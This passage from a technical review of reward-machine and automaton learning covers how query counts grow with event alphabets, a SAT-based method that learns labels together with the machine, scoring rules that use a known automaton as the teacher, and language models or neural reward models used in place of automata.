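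| QUINTIC, by Hsiung and colleagues | 25 target automata | Varied | Varied | Program | Counterexamples, with or without their correct value |
| Rahmani and Fu | Bee robot in a garden | 3 | 6 | Program | Nothing |

The 40-state automaton has a one-symbol alphabet, so each state has only one transition. Rahmani and Fu's learner is the only one that works from comparisons alone, but it needed thousands of them for six states.

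For their car experiment, Shah and colleagues randomly generated 100 artificial drivers and the order in which each ranked the options.

### Alphabets that double with every event

A symbol in REMAP is the set of events that hold at one step, so each event added to the list doubles the number of symbols. REMAP's table extends at least one prefix for each state by every symbol, so it contains at least one word for every transition. Connecting all these words and the empty word in a single ranking takes at least as many comparisons as there are transitions. The minimum for a four-state Moore machine is as follows.

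| Events | Symbols | Comparisons, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

At 15 seconds per comparison, a person would need 17 hours to answer the comparisons in the last row. Learning from a fixed sample doesn't avoid this problem, because Rahmani and Fu's guarantee holds only if the words in the sample exercise every transition.

The easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to leave out combinations of events that cannot occur. The bee robot pollinates one flower at a time, so Rahmani and Fu use three symbols for three kinds of flower instead of the eight REMAP would use. If no two of ten events ever coincide, 11 symbols are enough, one for each event and one for "nothing happened", and the minimum number of comparisons falls from 4,096 to 44.

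People may also not have considered what should happen when events occur together. In six of the ten CraftWorld tasks, the original reward machines let the agent do two things in either order but contained conflicting rules for when both happened at the same step. Hsiung and colleagues added a state for this case, in which one of the two events must happen again before the agent can move on. One could equally argue that doing both at once completes both. A person teaching the task would have to choose between these rules for the learner, even if the two events could never coincide because they happened in different places.

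Symbolic automata replace long lists of symbols with formulas, so a single transition might apply whenever "coffee and not office" holds. After REMAP finishes, a program puts its output in this form by collecting all the symbols that lead from one state to another with the same reward and simplifying them into a formula. This makes the output easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of queries, because REMAP has already made queries about every symbol.

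To save queries, a learner would have to infer each formula from a few symbols. Hsiung and colleagues cite algorithms that learn symbolic automata, but none of them uses comparisons. Shah and colleagues leave symbolic automata to future work.

Restricting the machines a learner considers could greatly reduce the number of comparisons it needs. Suppose a reward machine has four states and ten possible events, and each state has at most one transition to another state. A single event triggers that transition, which gives a reward of 0 or 1, and anything else leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. Each state then has 10 × 3 × 2 + 1 = 61 possibilities, so there are 61⁴, or about 13.8 million, machines. In principle, 15 comparisons with three possible answers each could distinguish them. The coffee task fits this description, but a learner that assumed single triggers could never learn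 a task that requires two events at the same step.

### Learning the labels together with the machine

All four methods assume that someone has already chosen the relevant events and can detect them. Shehab and colleagues removed this assumption in April 2026, though their method learns from an expert's policy instead of comparisons. It uses the squares of a grid that the expert has passed through and how the expert then acts to infer a label for every square, along with the machine's transitions.

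Their SAT encoding has two kinds of variable. One states where each label leads from each machine state, and the other states which label each square has. Every square must have exactly one label. Together, the variables determine a matrix Mₖ for each square k, whose entry in row j and column i is 1 if entering the square moves the machine from state i to state j, and 0 otherwise. If the expert passes through squares k₁, k₂, …, kₜ, the machine ends in the state marked by the 1 in the vector

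v = Mₖₜ … Mₖ₂ Mₖ₁ e₁,

where e₁ has a 1 in the first position, for the initial state, and 0 elsewhere. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two different paths, the vectors for those paths must differ.

The number of such pairs soon becomes unmanageable. When an agent patrolled four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid, paths of up to nine squares gave 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore select pairs in rounds:

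1. The solver uses short paths to produce a set of candidates, each consisting of a machine and a labelling.
2. The program takes a sample of the candidates and searches for pairs of paths, one square longer, that about half of them send to the same machine state and the rest send to different states.
3. It checks the expert's behaviour after the most evenly dividing pairs, up to 250 of them. If the expert acts differently after the two paths, every candidate that sends them to the same state is wrong.
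4. The solver removes those candidates, and the program moves on to longer paths until the remaining candidates differ only in how they name states and labels.

The method worked on both tasks that Shehab and colleagues tried. In the first, a robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In the second, it patrols four rooms.

| | Pickup and drop-off | Patrol |
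|---|---|---|
| Initial path length | 3 | 6 |
| Candidates at that length | Over 150,000 (10,000 kept) | 1,152 |
| Candidates sampled per round | 100 | 200 |
| Trials that found the true machine and labels | 15 of 15, by length 12 | 29 of 30, by length 13 |

Choosing pairs at random was much less effective. On the patrol task, it left an average of 378 candidates at length 13. On the pickup task, it found no useful constraints even at length 20. On the patrol task, careful selection also reduced the memory for pairs to 0.147 gigabytes and the running time from about two hours to one. Solving the initial problem with paths of length 6 took most of that hour.

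These are still grids of 16 squares, and the learner knew the expert's policy exactly. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method. For richer environments, they suggest using pre-trained models to learn labels from a robot's perceptions.

The encoding could work with comparisons under the final-output rule, because a strict preference between two paths also implies that they end in different machine states. Under the return rule, a preference doesn't imply this, so the encoding would need changing. A person also could not supply nearly as much data as the patrol test used, which started from 6,895 paths and allowed up to 1,750 more pairs over seven rounds. An available policy can be checked automatically, but a person has to judge every pair.

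### Words that nobody can perform

A person can judge a word only if someone can show or describe a trajectory that produces it. In the OfficeWorld example at the start, the office is three steps from the coffee machine, so no trajectory produces the two-symbol word {coffee}, {office}. REMAP may still query it.

If steps without events never change the machine's state, the program can insert as many of them as the agent needs to get from one place to the next. Rahmani and Fu make this assumption in the garden. Shehab and colleagues offer a similar option, in which immediately repeating a label has no further effect. Such assumptions let the agent perform many more words, but they exclude tasks that depend on timing, such as Xu and colleagues' driving task.

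Other words remain impossible, for example because they require two distant events to happen at once. The learner could leave the table cells for these words empty. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Moeller and co-authors on learning automata from a teacher who cannot answer every query. But an incomplete row may match several others, and finding the matches that give the smallest automaton is again the NP-hard problem of DFA identification.

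A program can also answer some queries without asking the person, as Shah and colleagues' robot did with the rules it had in advance. A model of the environment could similarly identify impossible words.

Searching only among possible trajectories, as Shehab and colleagues do, would be better still. Their program finds new paths by a randomised search through the grid, so the agent could take every path in its queries. The same approach could select pairs for a person to compare, if the learner knows how the environment works.

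### A known automaton as the teacher

Another way to spare people is to let a known automaton do the comparing, as in *RLAF*. The system can rank trajectories by either of two scoring rules. The first is

score = wₛN − w_d d,

where N is the number of subgoals completed in the right order, d is the distance to the next subgoal, and wₛ is much larger than w_d.

If the weights are 100 and 1, an agent that has fetched coffee and stops three squares from the office scores 97, while one that stops next to the coffee machine without fetching any scores −1. The system uses the scores only to decide which trajectory is better and doesn't add them to the agent's reward, so the designer doesn't have to choose exact reward values.

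The second rule assigns a value to each DFA transition and adds up the values along the trajectory. The values can come from an agent trained in another environment with the same task structure. Each value is then the average of that agent's estimates of future reward in the situations where the transition occurred. This lets the system reuse what the first agent learned even if the new environment has a different layout.

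The static version learns the reward function once and then trains a policy, while the dynamic version alternates between improving the reward function and improving the policy. *RLAF* reports effective policies in grid and continuous environments, often better than those from reward machines or rewards based on temporal logic. It also proves that the learned policy is close to optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward function can represent the task, and the agent explores enough.

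This reverses the inference problem, so it is useful only when someone can already write the DFA. It cannot be used to discover what a person wants, and a mistake in the DFA will carry over into the preferences.

The same design could provide programmed teachers for testing automaton learners, but the first scoring rule would have to change because it depends on distance, which the words do not record. Two trajectories can both produce the word c but rank differently because one ends closer to the office, and no automaton that reads only the words can reproduce that ranking. Setting w_d to 0 would solve this, since a Moore machine can output the number of completed subgoals.

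The second scoring rule is an undiscounted return rule with the transition values as rewards, so it suits QUINTIC better than REMAP. It can also favour delay, because if the estimates of future reward are positive throughout the task, every extra step raises the score even when the agent makes no progress. Comparing trajectories of equal length would reduce this problem.

### Language models as teachers

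A language model could write an automaton from a task description, or it could answer the learner's queries. *RLAF* mentions that existing tools can help turn plain-language instructions into DFAs. A person's comparisons could then resolve ambiguities in the instructions.

For example, "bring me coffee" doesn't specify whether a second delivery is worth anything. A model could propose one machine that rewards only the first delivery and another that rewards every delivery. The learner would then ask the person to compare co with coco. Under the undiscounted return rule, a tie supports the first machine and a preference for coco supports the second. One comparison settles the question, whereas a learner starting from nothing would need many. But if both proposals are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the mistake, so the learner still needs independent tests.

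The evidence on answering queries comes from tests that used labels. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes when it wrote a program to answer than when it answered directly. A model that can write such a program already has a nearly correct description of the task, so the queries mainly convert that description into an automaton. This conversion is useful if someone wants a compact automaton to inspect or use in training.

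Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but accuracy on a well-defined task doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular person wants. If the person hasn't said whether a second coffee is welcome, the model's answer is only a guess. It would be safer to use the model for questions whose answers follow from the instructions and have the person answer the rest.

### Automata and neural reward models

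Neural networks can learn rewards from comparisons without a list of events or a labelling function, and they already work on a much larger scale than the automata in this literature. Hsiung and colleagues note that people's preferences are used to fine-tune language models, and nobody could list in advance every event that matters in a conversation. A network that reads the whole trajectory can also handle tasks that depend on history. The teacher does not have to answer equivalence queries, and an occasional contradictory answer need not stop training.

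Automata are appealing because many tasks have only a few stages. If the events are known and few, there is far less to learn in a small machine than in a network with thousands of weights. People can also inspect the machine for obvious mistakes, whereas they would have to test a network to find them. A preference automaton can leave two outcomes unranked, which a Bradley–Terry model cannot do.

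Proofs of correctness are another advantage, but they apply only if the teacher follows the assumed rule and the labels contain everything that matters. Smaller diagrams are easier to read, but even one with three states is easy to check only if its transitions have short labels.

None of the four main papers directly tests these arguments. The papers measure their learners against other automaton learners or the true automaton, and none trains a neural reward model on the same preference comparisons. The experiments in *RLAF* come closer, because they compare agents trained on a learned reward with agents trained on reward machines. But the preferences come from a known automaton, so the experiments don't show which method would learn more from the same human answers.

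A fair experiment would also have to separate the benefit of the automaton from the benefit of the labels. A network given only the agent's current square cannot learn the coffee task, but one given the sequence of labelled events might learn it easily. If REMAP outperformed the first network but not the second, its advantage over the first would come mostly from the labelling function.
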